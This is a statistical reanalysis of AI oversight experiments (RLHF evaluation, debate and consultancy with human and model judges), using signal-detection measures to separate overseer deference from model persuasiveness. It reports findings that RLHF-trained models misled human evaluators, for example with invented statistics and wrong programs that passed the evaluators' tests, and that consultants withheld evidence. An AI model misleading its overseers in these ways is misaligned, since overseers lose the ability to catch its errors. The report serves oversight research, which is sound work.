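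Memory researchers similarly disagree about whether signals are graded or all-or-none. Wixted describes threshold theories, in which a person either has a memory signal or guesses, and argues that graded confidence challenges them. *You Cannot "Count" How Many Items People Remember in Visual Working Memory* (Williams, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) tested this for visual working memory using confidence reports and found that signals varied continuously in strength. The copying model combines the two ideas, since the overseer has graded evidence about the outputs it reads and no evidence about the others.

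### Planted errors, reading times and reasons

The most direct test for copying is to plant errors that any reader would catch. Suppose the planted errors look four standard deviations more suspicious than a typical right output. Of the two overseers with H = 0.42 and F = 0.08, the one that reads everything would reject more than 99% of these errors, and the one that copies half the time would reject 50% (own calculation). The share of planted errors that an overseer accepts is therefore an estimate of g, and dividing H and F by 1 − g gives its rates on the outputs it reads.

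This correction needs a lot of planted errors. If the overseer rejects 25 of 50 planted errors, the 95% interval for g runs from 37% to 63%, and the true d' could be 1.56 or any higher value. If the overseer rejects 100 of 200, the true d' would lie between 1.72 and 2.83, before allowing for uncertainty in H and F (own calculation).

The planted errors must be obvious to someone who reads the answer but not to someone who only glances at it. If a wrong answer has a strange format, an overseer may notice it without reading, and g will come out too low. If the error is subtler than the researcher thinks, careful readers will miss it and g will come out too high. It helps to test the errors first on people who are paid to read closely.

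Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, found the same ambiguity in models that judge reasoning about images. A common test edits the image so that a false claim becomes true, then checks whether the verdict changes. If the verdict stays the same, the judge may have ignored the image, or used it but missed the edit. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore also measured how often, with the original image, each judge rated sound reasoning above reasoning with a planted visual error. A judge that ignores the image can do this at most half the time. On one set of 22 questions, Llama-3.2-Vision detected the planted error every time but scored zero on the edited-image test. Catching planted errors shows that an overseer used the evidence, but an overseer that misses them may still have used it, unless the errors were easy to see.

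Reading times can give a minimum for g. Nobody reads a 600-word answer in five seconds, so acceptances that fast are copies. Slower acceptances may also be copies, because an overseer may leave the page open while doing something else. The researcher can also ask overseers for their reasons, but should do so after the verdict and without warning, since a person who expects the question will read more carefully. The researcher should ask for a detail that only someone who had read the output would know, because a person or a language model can invent a general justification for any verdict. A language model always processes the whole text, so for a model, copying means giving a verdict that does not depend on the content. The researcher can test for this by swapping the content and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged.

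### A lowered guard or a more persuasive model

Even when an overseer reads everything, a higher c does not prove that it demands more evidence before rejecting. Suppose a model learns a style that makes all its answers, right and wrong, look half a standard deviation less suspicious. Both bell curves move to the left and the overseer's threshold stays where it was. If d' is 1 and the overseer started out neutral, H falls from 0.69 to 0.50 and F falls from 0.31 to 0.16. The rates would be the same if the answers had not changed and the overseer had moved its threshold half a standard deviation to the right. In both cases c rises from 0 to 0.5, because it measures the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the curves, which is the same whether the threshold or the curves moved.

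*Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* (Witt, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) makes this point about vision. Witt and colleagues simulated people judging whether a line was long (7 cm) or short (5 cm) under the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which outward-pointing tails make a line look longer and inward-pointing tails make it look shorter. The simulated observers answered "long" whenever a line looked longer than 6 cm, whichever way the tails pointed. The tails changed only how long the lines looked, yet they affected the criterion, c, and not d'. Changing the decision rule instead of the appearance gave similar values of c and d'.

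Researchers often make the mistake of treating any change in c as a change in strategy. Witt and colleagues discuss the illusion in which one flash of light accompanied by two beeps looks like two flashes. They calculated a d' of about 0.83 with one beep and 0.73 with two, but c differed greatly (0.62 and −1.04 once their formula is given its usual factor of −½). Other kinds of evidence make a convincing case that people really see a second flash, but by the usual reasoning the change in c would mean that the illusion is only a habit of answering "two".

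Witt and colleagues allow one exception. If a manipulation moves only the signal curve, as when a tone is either present or absent, they argue that the perceptual effect will appear in d' and that c will reflect decisions alone. This is not quite right for the standard c, which is measured from the midpoint between the curves. If wrong answers alone become more convincing by one standard deviation, d' falls by 1, but c also rises by 0.5 because the midpoint moves. The false-alarm rate, which is how often overseers reject right outputs, stays fixed. Any study of persuasive models therefore needs to report it along with how often overseers accept wrong outputs.

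### Evaluators before and after a model's training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder to catch. People had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. Each person saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The training reward imitated human verdicts on the same task in one question-answering experiment and came from general preferences between chatbot replies in the other. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed two simple tests.

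Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their outputs more often and made more mistakes in judging them. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific reward, from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general reward, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. Wen and colleagues call these acceptances false positives, but this report counts them as misses, so the hit rate H is one minus each figure.

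The study does not report F directly. The overall error rate combines both kinds of mistake, so we can solve for F if we know how often the model was right:

F = [error rate − (share wrong) × (1 − H)] / (share right)

The published error rates rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, from 40.8% to 48.2%, and from 31.3% to 45.7%. The table assumes that the models were right 50% of the time in question answering, where each question had two options, and 35% of the time in programming.

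| Experiment | Stage | H | F (derived) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | Before | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.36 | −0.05 |
| | After | 0.35 | 0.52 | −0.44 | 0.17 |
| Questions, general reward | Before | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| | After | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| Programming | Before | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.07 |
| | After | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

(Own calculation. With about 100 wrong and 100 right outputs per row, which the study's balanced sample of 200 suggests, the 95% intervals are roughly ±0.36 for d' and ±0.18 for c. They do not include the uncertainty in the assumed shares.)

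These values are approximate because the derivation applies the published miss rates to all wrong outputs, while those rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The table implies that approval rose by 8.5, 16.1 and 9.4 percentage points, but the actual increases were 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3. The general-reward rows are the least certain. If the model was right only 40% of the time, d' in that experiment would hardly fall (from 0.55 to 0.50) and c would rise from 0.19 to 0.78. In the other two experiments, the fall in d' stays between 0.55 and 0.87 if the assumed share of correct outputs is ten points higher or lower.

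In those two experiments, people caught fewer wrong outputs after training but did not reject fewer right ones. Both rates would have fallen if people had become less wary or had been copying. More likely, wrong outputs became more convincing while right ones did not. With the task-specific reward, d' fell below zero, so people were more likely to reject a right answer than a wrong one.

With the general reward, both rates fell, which could mean either that people applied a laxer standard or that the answers were more persuasive in general. Wen and colleagues assigned the questions at random and hid which model had produced each answer, so people could not have adopted a laxer standard for the trained model in advance. But an answer could still lead a reader to relax their standard as they read it, for example by sounding authoritative.

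The evaluators' comments and tests are better evidence of what changed. One person who accepted a wrong answer wrote that its "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but the model had invented the statistics. In programming, wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while examples from the trained model passed every test the evaluator tried. An evaluator who sees such a program pass several tests has been misled by the results and has not become less demanding.

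Wen and colleagues also measured effort. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model's training. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and used slightly more tests. The time spent on the questions is weak evidence of effort, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and almost anyone would run out of time. The extra tests are better evidence that evaluators were not simply copying the model. But the researchers had dismissed some candidates during practice for "blind agreement" with the model, so the study cannot show how often an unselected group would copy.

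The scoring also affects c. Evaluators chose one of five confidence levels, and counting "unsure" as a rejection makes them look less accepting than leaving those answers out would. Five levels would be enough to draw an ROC curve, but the study shows the distribution of confidence only for wrong outputs. Publishing the same distribution for correct outputs would replace the derived F with a measured one.

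Researchers also dispute what caused the models to change. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that bugs made the training unrealistic. According to their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the training code cut the stories to 482 tokens, so the model usually lacked the information to answer, and the reward models never received the stories at all. When they ran the general-reward experiment with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose during training. The original researchers reply that truncation is common in practice and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who lack the time to check.

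Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. Their criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but it does not change how people responded to the outputs. It also supports the table's 50% assumption, since a model without the relevant passage can do little better than chance on a two-option question. They also measured the 35% used for programming, on what they took to be the same test data, and describe it as similar to the original model's accuracy.

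### Pooling overseers with different thresholds

The values for Wen and colleagues come from pooling all the evaluators, and pooling can lower d' even when nobody copies and no model becomes more persuasive. If two overseers have the same d' but different thresholds, their results are two points on one ROC curve. The average of those points lies on the straight line between them, which runs below the curve. In an earlier example, pooling reduced a d' of 2 to 1.28.

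There is a simple formula when a large group shares one d' and its thresholds follow a bell curve:

pooled d' = d' / √(1 + s²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the overseers' thresholds. If every overseer has a d' of 2, the pooled d' is 1.79 when s is 0.5, 1.41 when s is 1, and 1.11 when s is 1.5. The pooled c shrinks by the same factor, so pooling also understates the group's average deference (own calculation).

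This matters most when an intervention affects some people more than others. Suppose everyone starts with a d' of 2 and a neutral threshold, and a new interface makes half of them highly deferential (c = 2) and leaves the rest unchanged. The pooled rates become H = 0.50 and F = 0.08, which give a d' of 1.40 and a c of 0.70 (own calculation). The researcher would report that the interface had damaged people's ability to detect errors, although nobody's ability had changed.

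Pooling can also hide who is copying. The pooled rates in the first example are 0.42 and 0.08 whether every overseer copies half the time or half of them copy everything and the other half copy nothing. Individual results would distinguish the two cases, because in the second case half the overseers would never reject anything.

Pooling cannot account for the main result in Wen and colleagues' study. The same evaluators judged both models, so any stable differences between evaluators affected both sets of figures. To reduce d' in programming from 0.94 to 0.26 by itself, the spread of thresholds, s, would have to rise from 0 to about 3.4. About two-thirds of the evaluators would then accept more than 90% of the outputs or reject more than 90% (own calculation). With the task-specific reward, d' fell below zero, which no spread of thresholds can cause.

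### Which conclusions survive, and how to repair the rest

Despite these three problems, we can still draw some firm conclusions from d' and c. If H is reliably above F, at least some overseers can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Copying, uniform persuasion and a spread of thresholds cannot create that difference, as long as every overseer sees the same mix of right and wrong outputs. The best overseer's d' is then at least as high as the pooled d'. The average overseer's d' may be lower, because an overseer who accepts nearly everything contributes few rejections and so has little influence on the pooled value.

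A d' reliably below zero is also still informative, for the same reason. Something about the wrong outputs must be making them look better than the right ones. Opposite movements in H and F are informative too, because copying, a new threshold and uniform persuasion all move them in the same direction. Only a change in the spread of thresholds could produce the same pattern, and a researcher can rule that out by checking whether the pattern holds within individual overseers.

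An overseer may have a low d' because it has not checked the outputs, so a low score does not show that it lacks the ability to find errors. Similarly, c may rise because the outputs have become more convincing, even if the overseer has not become more trusting.

Better study designs can fix most of these problems. Researchers can plant obvious errors to estimate how much an overseer copies, and use individual or hierarchical estimates to handle differing thresholds. To tell whether a new model's outputs are more persuasive or overseers have become more lenient, they can mix the same set of reference outputs into both conditions. Overseers who have become more lenient in general will also accept more of the reference outputs, but their verdicts on these will stay the same if only the new model's outputs have become more convincing. According to the earlier table of trial numbers, about 60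 wrong and 60 right reference outputs per condition can be enough. Reference outputs cannot detect leniency that occurs only while an overseer is reading a persuasive answer. Detecting it requires records of what the overseer checked, such as the tests it ran or the passages it opened.

Wixted recommends forced choice to researchers who want to avoid disputes about measurement. In oversight, forced choice removes the effects of differing thresholds and of persuasion that helps both answers equally, but it doesn't solve the problem of copying. An overseer with a d' of 2 that picks at random on half the trials would be right 71% of the time instead of 92%, which converts to a d' of 0.79 (own calculation). Plain accept/reject verdicts would underestimate its d' by less, giving 1.20.

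## Reanalysis of debate and consultancy with human judges

In three published experiments, people judged both debates and consultancies. From the published figures, we can estimate, at least roughly, how well the judges told right answers from wrong ones and how readily they believed an expert.

### Human and AI consultants

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates on the debate team, to act as both experts and judges. The questions concerned science-fiction stories that the experts could read and the judge could not. Experts could show the judge short passages, which the software certified as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Judges usually started undecided, with probabilities between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Humans served as experts in 96 consultancies and 154 debates, and GPT-4 did so in another 76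 consultancies and 87 debates.

Human consultants who argued for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, so H is 0.60. Overall accuracy was 74%, or 71 correct verdicts and 25 errors. If half of the 96 consultants defended a wrong answer, judges accepted a wrong answer in 19 of those errors and rejected a right one in the other six, so they believed honest consultants about 88% of the time.

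The split may not have been exactly even, because each consultant's side was assigned at random. The researchers also tagged every error by its cause, and these tags narrow down the possible splits. In five of the 25 errors, an honest expert had failed to present important evidence, so the consultant must have been defending the right answer. The splits that fit all these figures give a d' between 1.17 and 1.49 and a c between 0.33 and 0.49 (own calculation).

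With AI consultants, judges were right 87% of the time when the consultant defended a wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended a right one. The only counts that produce both percentages and the overall accuracy of 80% are 33 of 38 and 28 of 38.

| Consultant | H | F | d' (95% interval) | c (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 29/48 | 6/48 | 1.41 (0.84 to 1.99) | 0.44 (0.15 to 0.73) |
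| AI | 33/38 | 10/38 | 1.75 (1.09 to 2.41) | −0.24 (−0.57 to 0.09) |

(Own calculation. The human row assumes an even split.)

The two criteria differ by 0.69 (0.25 to 1.13, p = 0.002), and the difference remains significant for every split that fits the published figures. The difference in d' is 0.34 (−0.54 to 1.22, p = 0.45). Judges therefore leaned towards believing human consultants but not AI ones. The experiment was far too small to show whether they were also better at catching the AI's false answers.

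The difference in criterion could reflect GPT-4's weak arguments rather than greater wariness of AI among the judges. A consultant whose arguments are weak on both sides of a question also raises H and F together. GPT-4 filled about a third of its quotation allowance with new material, while human consultants filled four-fifths of theirs. A quarter of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 2% for human consultants. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could become confident after catching the AI in a clumsy lie, but remained doubtful when it was honest.

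In 13 of the 25 errors with human consultants, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant who was defending a wrong answer, so the judges were not simply taking consultants at their word. Withholding evidence makes only the wrong answers more convincing, which raises c even if the judge's standards stay the same. The participants discussed such failures in regular feedback sessions. They advised judges to ask for specific passages by line number, to confront the consultant with a story supporting the other answer, and not to believe experts merely because they engage with the judge's questions.

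Pooling is a bigger concern for the AI row. The researchers fitted a statistical model that lets judges differ in skill, and the differences were much larger with AI consultants than in any other condition. The model's estimates imply that a judge one standard deviation below average would be right about 52% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation above average about 97% (own calculation). The pooled d' of 1.75 may therefore describe few of the judges.

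### How much did the opponent add?

Judges were right in 84% of the debates between human experts, ten percentage points more than in consultancy. The forced-choice formula gives the share of this gain expected from the change of format alone.

| Experts | Debate accuracy predicted from consultancy | Debate accuracy observed |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 84% (72 to 92) | 130/154 = 84% (78 to 89) |
| AI | 89% (78 to 96) | 68/87 = 78% (68 to 86) |

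(Own calculation, with 95% intervals. The counts for debate come from the published percentages.)

With human experts, a neutral threshold would have raised consultancy accuracy from 74% to 76%, and choosing between two answers instead of judging one would have raised it to 84%. This prediction matches the observed accuracy in debate, leaving no difference for rebuttal to explain. However, the consultancy data are so sparse that d' in debate could be as much as 0.69 higher than in consultancy, or 0.65 lower (own calculation).

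The formula also assumes that each debater's case is as informative as a consultant's, but debaters wrote less. Consultants could write twice as much per round, and consultancies lasted 4.0 rounds on average, compared with 2.7 for debates. Multiplying these averages by the characters written per round gives about 4,000 characters from a consultant and 1,800 from each debater (own calculation). Judges also saw less of the story in debates (3.5%) than in consultancies (5.8%). Despite having less evidence, judges showed the same discrimination in debates. If shorter cases are less informative, something else about debate made up for the loss, and rebuttal is an obvious candidate.

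With AI experts, debate fell 11 points short of the prediction. The shortfall could be chance (p = 0.10), but it has a plausible explanation. GPT-4 was easy to expose under questioning, and a consultancy judge could concentrate on one expert. In debate, the AI experts repeated even more of their quotations, and judges rated them well below human debaters at responding to their opponents.

More rebuttal might have prevented some of the errors in the human debates. In 6 of the 24 wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after the opening statements, before either side could reply. Michael and colleagues propose requiring another round. But judges may have reached some correct verdicts just as early, so the errors alone do not establish that waiting would have helped. In 11 of the 24 wrong verdicts, the honest debater had overlooked an important piece of evidence, which further rounds would correct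 only if the debater then found it.

The trial-level records are public, in Michael, Rein and Bowman's *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"* (2023). Every judge reported a probability in every round, so the records could be used to plot a full ROC curve for consultancy. They could also show exactly how many consultants argued for the right answer and how many for the wrong one.

### A larger experiment with AI experts

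In the final test of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions about the same kind of hidden story. The experts were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, and for each argument a second model picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts. Each judge questioned the experts directly in some trials and only read a finished transcript in others. Consultants could write 300 words per round and debaters 150 each, so both kinds of transcript had the same total length.

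Judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates, making 161 errors in all. The published percentages for each cause of error are consistent with 104 errors in about 472 consultancies and 57 in about 481 debates (own calculation).

The paper plots consultancy accuracy separately for consultants defending right and wrong answers, and the listed causes of error narrow down how many errors fall in each group. About 77 of the 104 errors are tagged "cannot extract key evidence", which applies only when the consultant defends a wrong answer. About 14 are tagged for poor choice of quotations by the expert on the correct side, who in consultancy must be a consultant defending the right answer. The number of misses is therefore between 77 and 90, and the rest of the 104 errors are false alarms.

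| | Fewest possible misses | Most possible misses |
|---|---|---|
| H | 159/236 = 0.67 | 146/236 = 0.62 |
| F | 27/236 = 0.11 | 14/236 = 0.06 |
| d' (95% interval) | 1.65 (1.39 to 1.92) | 1.86 (1.56 to 2.17) |
| c (95% interval) | 0.38 (0.24 to 0.51) | 0.63 (0.48 to 0.78) |
| Predicted debate accuracy | 88% (84 to 91) | 91% (86 to 94) |

(Own calculation, assuming that half of the consultants were wrong. Moving 20 cases from one side to the other changes d' by at most 0.06 and c by at most 0.07.)

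The judges leaned towards acceptance whichever column is closer to the truth. Another common tag, "judge too trusting", also applies only to wrong consultants. Unless this tag overlaps almost completely with "cannot extract key evidence", the true values are nearer to the right-hand column.

Judges were right in 88% of the debates (85 to 91), which again is no higher than we would expect from the change of format alone. The d' for debate is 0.02 above that for consultancy in the first column and 0.19 below it in the second, and the 95% intervals for these differences have upper ends of 0.36 and 0.18 (own calculation). The intervals treat the verdicts as independent, although each question received about ten consultancy verdicts. If verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.1, the intervals should be about 1.4 times as wide. Even so, a large benefit from rebuttal is harder to reconcile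 with this experiment than with the first. As before, though, each debater had only half as many words as a consultant.

The causes of error in debate support the same conclusion. In 67% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, and in 26% it had not answered its opponent adequately. Letting human judges question the debaters did not change debate accuracy. Better evidence from the honest debater would probably have helped more than further exchanges.

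### Which judges were too trusting?

The researchers applied the tag "judge too trusting" when a judge agreed with a wrong consultant who had offered no plausible evidence. The tag covers about 15 of the 104 consultancy errors, or roughly 6% of all cases in which the consultant was wrong. This small share is the closest the data come to a measure of copying. If judges had copied 6% of all their verdicts, their d' on the rest would be 1.94 instead of the 1.86 in the right-hand column (own calculation). In most of the other misses, the judge asked for contrary evidence and the consultant avoided showing it. The judge then could not tell whether the consultant was hiding evidence or none existed.

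A lean towards acceptance also helps explain why judges' accuracy varied more with wrong consultants than with right ones. Different thresholds would produce this pattern even among judges who were equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, two judges with a d' of 1.8, one with c = 0 and the other with c = 1, would reject 82% and 46% of wrong answers, a gap of 36 points, but accept 82% and 97% of right ones, a gap of 16 points (own calculation).

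Another 519 verdicts involve weaker experts, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. With these consultants, judges' accuracy on right answers was closer to their accuracy on wrong answers. The gap between the two is zero for a neutral judge and widens as the judge leans towards acceptance. The more persuasive consultants therefore produced the higher criterion, as the human consultants did in the first experiment. In both cases, the judges may have kept the same standards throughout.

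The researchers also drew an ROC curve from the judges' confidence in 3,315 verdicts. These verdicts come from the final test and seven earlier experiments that used different models, prompts and word limits, so the curve's shape partly reflects differences between experiments. A curve for measuring deference would use only the consultancies from one experiment, with the judge's probability that the consultant is wrong as the rating. The public code release, ucl-dark's *LLM Debate*, lists the debates from the human trial among its data but doesn't mention a table of the human verdicts.

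In one published result, for debates that judges only read, 65% of verdicts were given with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of these were correct. An ideal judge with the same overall accuracy who kept the same share of verdicts would have been right on 97% of them (own calculation). The gap could be due to chance, since only about 156 verdicts remained. These judges had a fairly good idea of which verdicts to doubt, unlike the language models that gave the same few confidence values over and over.

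### Judges who stated a belief first

In both experiments, the judges started with almost no opinion. Carro and colleagues instead chose ten scientific and technological topics that laypeople might already have mistaken views about, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 argued for one or both of two statements. Accuracy rose by 16 points, to 57.6%, among the 92 people who read a debate and fell slightly, to 48.8%, among the 80 who questioned a consultant.

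Because every judge answered before and after, the published percentages show how many judges changed their minds and in which direction. They can also be treated as data from a signal detection experiment in which judges review their own first answers. A wrong first answer is the signal, and abandoning it is a hit.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers abandoned | 16 of 39 (41%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
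| Right first answers abandoned | 18 of 41 (44%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| d' for changing one's mind (95% interval) | −0.07 (−0.63 to 0.48) | 0.87 (0.24 to 1.51) |
| c for changing one's mind (95% interval) | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.47) | 0.82 (0.50 to 1.13) |

(Own calculation. Here a positive c means leaning towards keeping one's first answer.)

Far fewer people abandoned right answers after a debate than after a consultancy, 11% compared with 44%, a difference of 33 points (15 to 51). Debate did not correct a larger share of mistakes. People changed their minds less often and more selectively after a debate than after a consultancy, when they did so almost regardless of whether they had been right. The difference in d' between the two formats is 0.95 (0.10 to 1.79), so there is evidence of greater selectivity, but it is not strong.

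Consultancy also raised the judges' average confidence from 57% to 73%, although their accuracy fell slightly. In debate, average confidence rose from 58% to 68%, and accuracy rose too.

Final accuracy is less encouraging than the improvement. Debate readers ended with 53 right answers out of 92, and the 95% interval of 47 to 67% includes the 50% expected from guessing. Their final nine-point lead over consultancy has an interval from −6 to 24 (own calculation). The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts in each field check them, so some answers scored as errors may have been correct.

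Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. This tests whether readers learned something about the topic or only adopted a verdict. Their accuracy was 58.4% (interval 49 to 67%), about the same as when the question matched the debate and again not reliably above chance.

None of these figures gives the criterion for believing the consultant. Calculating it requires knowing how often people accepted the consultant's statement when it was true and how often they accepted it when it was false. If the consultant was wrong half the time, an accuracy of 48.8% means that d' was close to zero, but the criterion could have been almost anything.

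The number of people who changed their answer, 34 of 80, sets an upper limit on c. If half of the 80 had disagreed with the consultant at first and all 34 switched to the consultant's side, 74 people would have ended up agreeing with the consultant, which gives a c of about 1.4. If as many people had moved away from the consultant as towards it, c would be zero (own calculation). Carro and colleagues have published their data, and knowing the side assigned to each consultant would make it possible to calculate the actual c.

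### The same claims with language models as judges

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 verdicts from language models. They ran consultancy with only one of these judges, Claude Sonnet 4. In some runs the model answered as itself, and in others its instructions assigned it a true or false general belief about the topic.

| Protocol | Wrong first answers abandoned | Right first answers abandoned | Accuracy before and after |
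|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, no assigned belief | 7 of 30 (23%) | 22 of 162 (14%) | 84.4%, 76.6% |
| Debate, no assigned belief | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) | 85.3%, 78.9% |
| Consultancy, assigned belief | 43 of 194 (22%) | 57 of 206 (28%) | 51.5%, 48.0% |
| Debate, assigned belief | 25 of 189 (13%) | 31 of 207 (15%) | 52.3%, 50.8% |

(Own calculation of the counts from the published percentages.)

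Without an assigned belief, the model abandoned wrong answers at a somewhat higher rate than right ones, but its accuracy still fell. It started with more than five times as many right answers as wrong ones, so even a low rate of mistaken changes outweighed the corrections. An overseer that already knows most of the answers can therefore lose much more accuracy than it can gain from hearing an expert.

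When the judge model was assigned a belief, the two protocols had opposite effects. Consultancy lowered accuracy from 92% to 75% when the belief was true and raised it from 11% to 21% when it was false. Carro and colleagues interpret this as deference to the single advocate, whatever the judge's prior belief. If the judge had followed the consultant on a fixed share of the claims and kept its first answer on the rest, that share would have been 40% with true beliefs and 26% with false ones (own calculation). Debate instead moved the judge's answers slightly further towards the assigned belief, with accuracy going from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and from 13% to 8% when it was false. With an advocate on each side, the judge had no single expert to follow and relied more on its instructions.

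The consultant argued for each statement equally often, and Claude Sonnet 4, judging with an assigned belief, changed its answer in 100 of 400 consultancies. Even if every change was towards the consultant, the judge accepted at most about 75% of the consultant's answers, which limits its deference to a c of at most 0.67 (own calculation). The corresponding limit for the human judges was 1.4.

Other models judged only debates. When they had no assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no significant change. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. It could answer many of the questions correctly before the debate, but reading both sides removed that advantage.

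Judges can also defer to one another. Carro and colleagues had panels of models discuss each debate before giving a final verdict. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, which combined different models with different assigned personas, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Again treating a wrong answer as the signal, d' for changing an answer was −0.39 in the uniform panels and 0.63 in the mixed ones (own calculation from published rates, without the counts needed for a confidence interval). Because the mixed panels varied both models and personas, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

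Human judges gained more from voting without discussion. When the researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority answer, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When people discussed a debate they had all read, their accuracy stayed at about 62%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

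## Reanalysis of debate and consultancy with language-model judges

Language models are cheap to run as judges, so experiments can include far more trials than they could with people. Kenton and colleagues made about five million model calls to compare protocols on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In their main experiments, Gemini Pro 1.5 played the experts and also served as a judge, alongside the weaker Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. In three "extractive" tasks, the judge could not see the article containing the answer. In five "closed" tasks, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the experts saw, so a weaker judge's only disadvantage was in ability. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the ninth task, which combined text with images.

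### Equal trust in right and wrong consultants

In open consultancy, where the consultant argues for its own answer, judges accepted wrong answers about as often as right ones, so H and F were nearly equal and d' was near zero. The judges also agreed with the consultant most of the time, which made c strongly positive. Kenton and colleagues plot the rates for each judge and type of task but don't list the numbers, so d' and c can't be calculated exactly. When d' is zero, though, c depends only on how often the judge agrees. It is 0.84 for a judge that accepts 80% of answers and 1.28 for one that accepts 90% (own calculation).

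The consultant was usually right, so the experiment contains few wrong answers with which to estimate H.

| Task type | Consultant right | Wrong answers | Accuracy of a judge that accepts 90% of all answers | 95% margin around a d' of zero for that judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 88% | 46 of 384 | 80% | ±0.53 |
| Closed | 84% | 102 of 640 | 77% | ±0.36 |
| Text with images | 71% | 37 of 128 | 67% | ±0.65 |

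(Own calculation from the published shares, treating each question as one independent verdict.)

Judges described as "equally convinced" could therefore still have a d' of around half a standard deviation. A judge with a d' of zero would still score 80% on the extractive tasks.

The wrong answers also fell on harder questions, as they usually do when a model chooses its own. Call the judge's d' on the questions the consultant gets right d(easy), and its d' on the others d(hard). If the judge applies one threshold to both kinds, open consultancy gives

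measured d' = ½ [d(easy) + d(hard)]

measured c = c + ¼ [d(easy) − d(hard)]

A measured d' of zero means that the two values cancel out. For example, the judge might have a d' of 1 on the easy questions and −1 on the hard ones, where the wrong answer sounds better than the right one. If the consultant had to argue both answers to every extractive question, this judge would be right 65% of the time with a neutral threshold. The difference in difficulty would also add 0.5 to its measured criterion (own calculation). Training a model on such verdicts would still reward its actual mistakes as often as its correct answers.

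### Did open debate raise discrimination?

Open debate raised H a lot and F a little compared with open consultancy. If d' had been exactly zero in open consultancy, lowering the threshold alone would have raised both rates equally, so d' must also have risen.

The change of format does not explain such a rise. Under the forced-choice model, hearing two independent arguments instead of one multiplies d' by √2, which leaves a d' of zero at zero. The conclusion is weaker if d' in consultancy was really 0.5. A judge that accepted 80% of wrong answers and 91% of right ones in consultancy could then accept 56% and 80% in debate through the format and a lower criterion alone (own calculation). That would also look like a large drop for wrong answers and a small one for right ones. Debate clearly lowered c and probably raised d', but the second claim depends on how literally we take "equally convinced".

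Judges in these debates did not know which answer the model preferred, so even the lower c, if positive, must come from the difficulty of the questions or the strength of the arguments.

On extractive tasks, every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate with a debate than when answering alone, which suggests that the debaters supplied useful evidence. On closed tasks, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate. Judges were still more accurate on these tasks after a debate than after a consultancy. Debate's advantage over consultancy here may come less from helping judges find errors than from being less likely to talk them out of what they already knew.

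### Two explanations for a score of 54%

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, language-model judges scored 54% in consultancy and 76% in debate on questions about hidden stories. Human judges in the same study scored 78% in consultancy and 88% in debate. As before, half the consultants defended a wrong answer.

The debate score converts to a d' of 1.00 (0.81 to 1.19). If the judge had a neutral threshold in consultancy, its d' in that format was only 0.20 (0.03 to 0.37), and the change of format alone would have brought debate accuracy to just 56%. On this reading, the debaters' arguments were far more useful than the consultants'. These figures are this report's own calculations, and the intervals assume the paper's larger set of 400 questions. On its smaller set of 47, they would be about three times as wide.

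But the same 54% could come from a judge that discriminates as well in consultancy as in debate and simply believes almost everyone.

| Judge in consultancy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | d' | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral and nearly blind | 46% | 54% | 0.20 | 0 | 54% |
| Perceptive and very deferential | 91% | 99% | 1.00 | 1.84 | 54% |

(Own calculation.)

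The paper charts how often right and wrong consultants won, and those two rates would show whether the judges were detecting errors or deferring to the consultant. Its other results are mixed, with some suggesting error detection and others deference.

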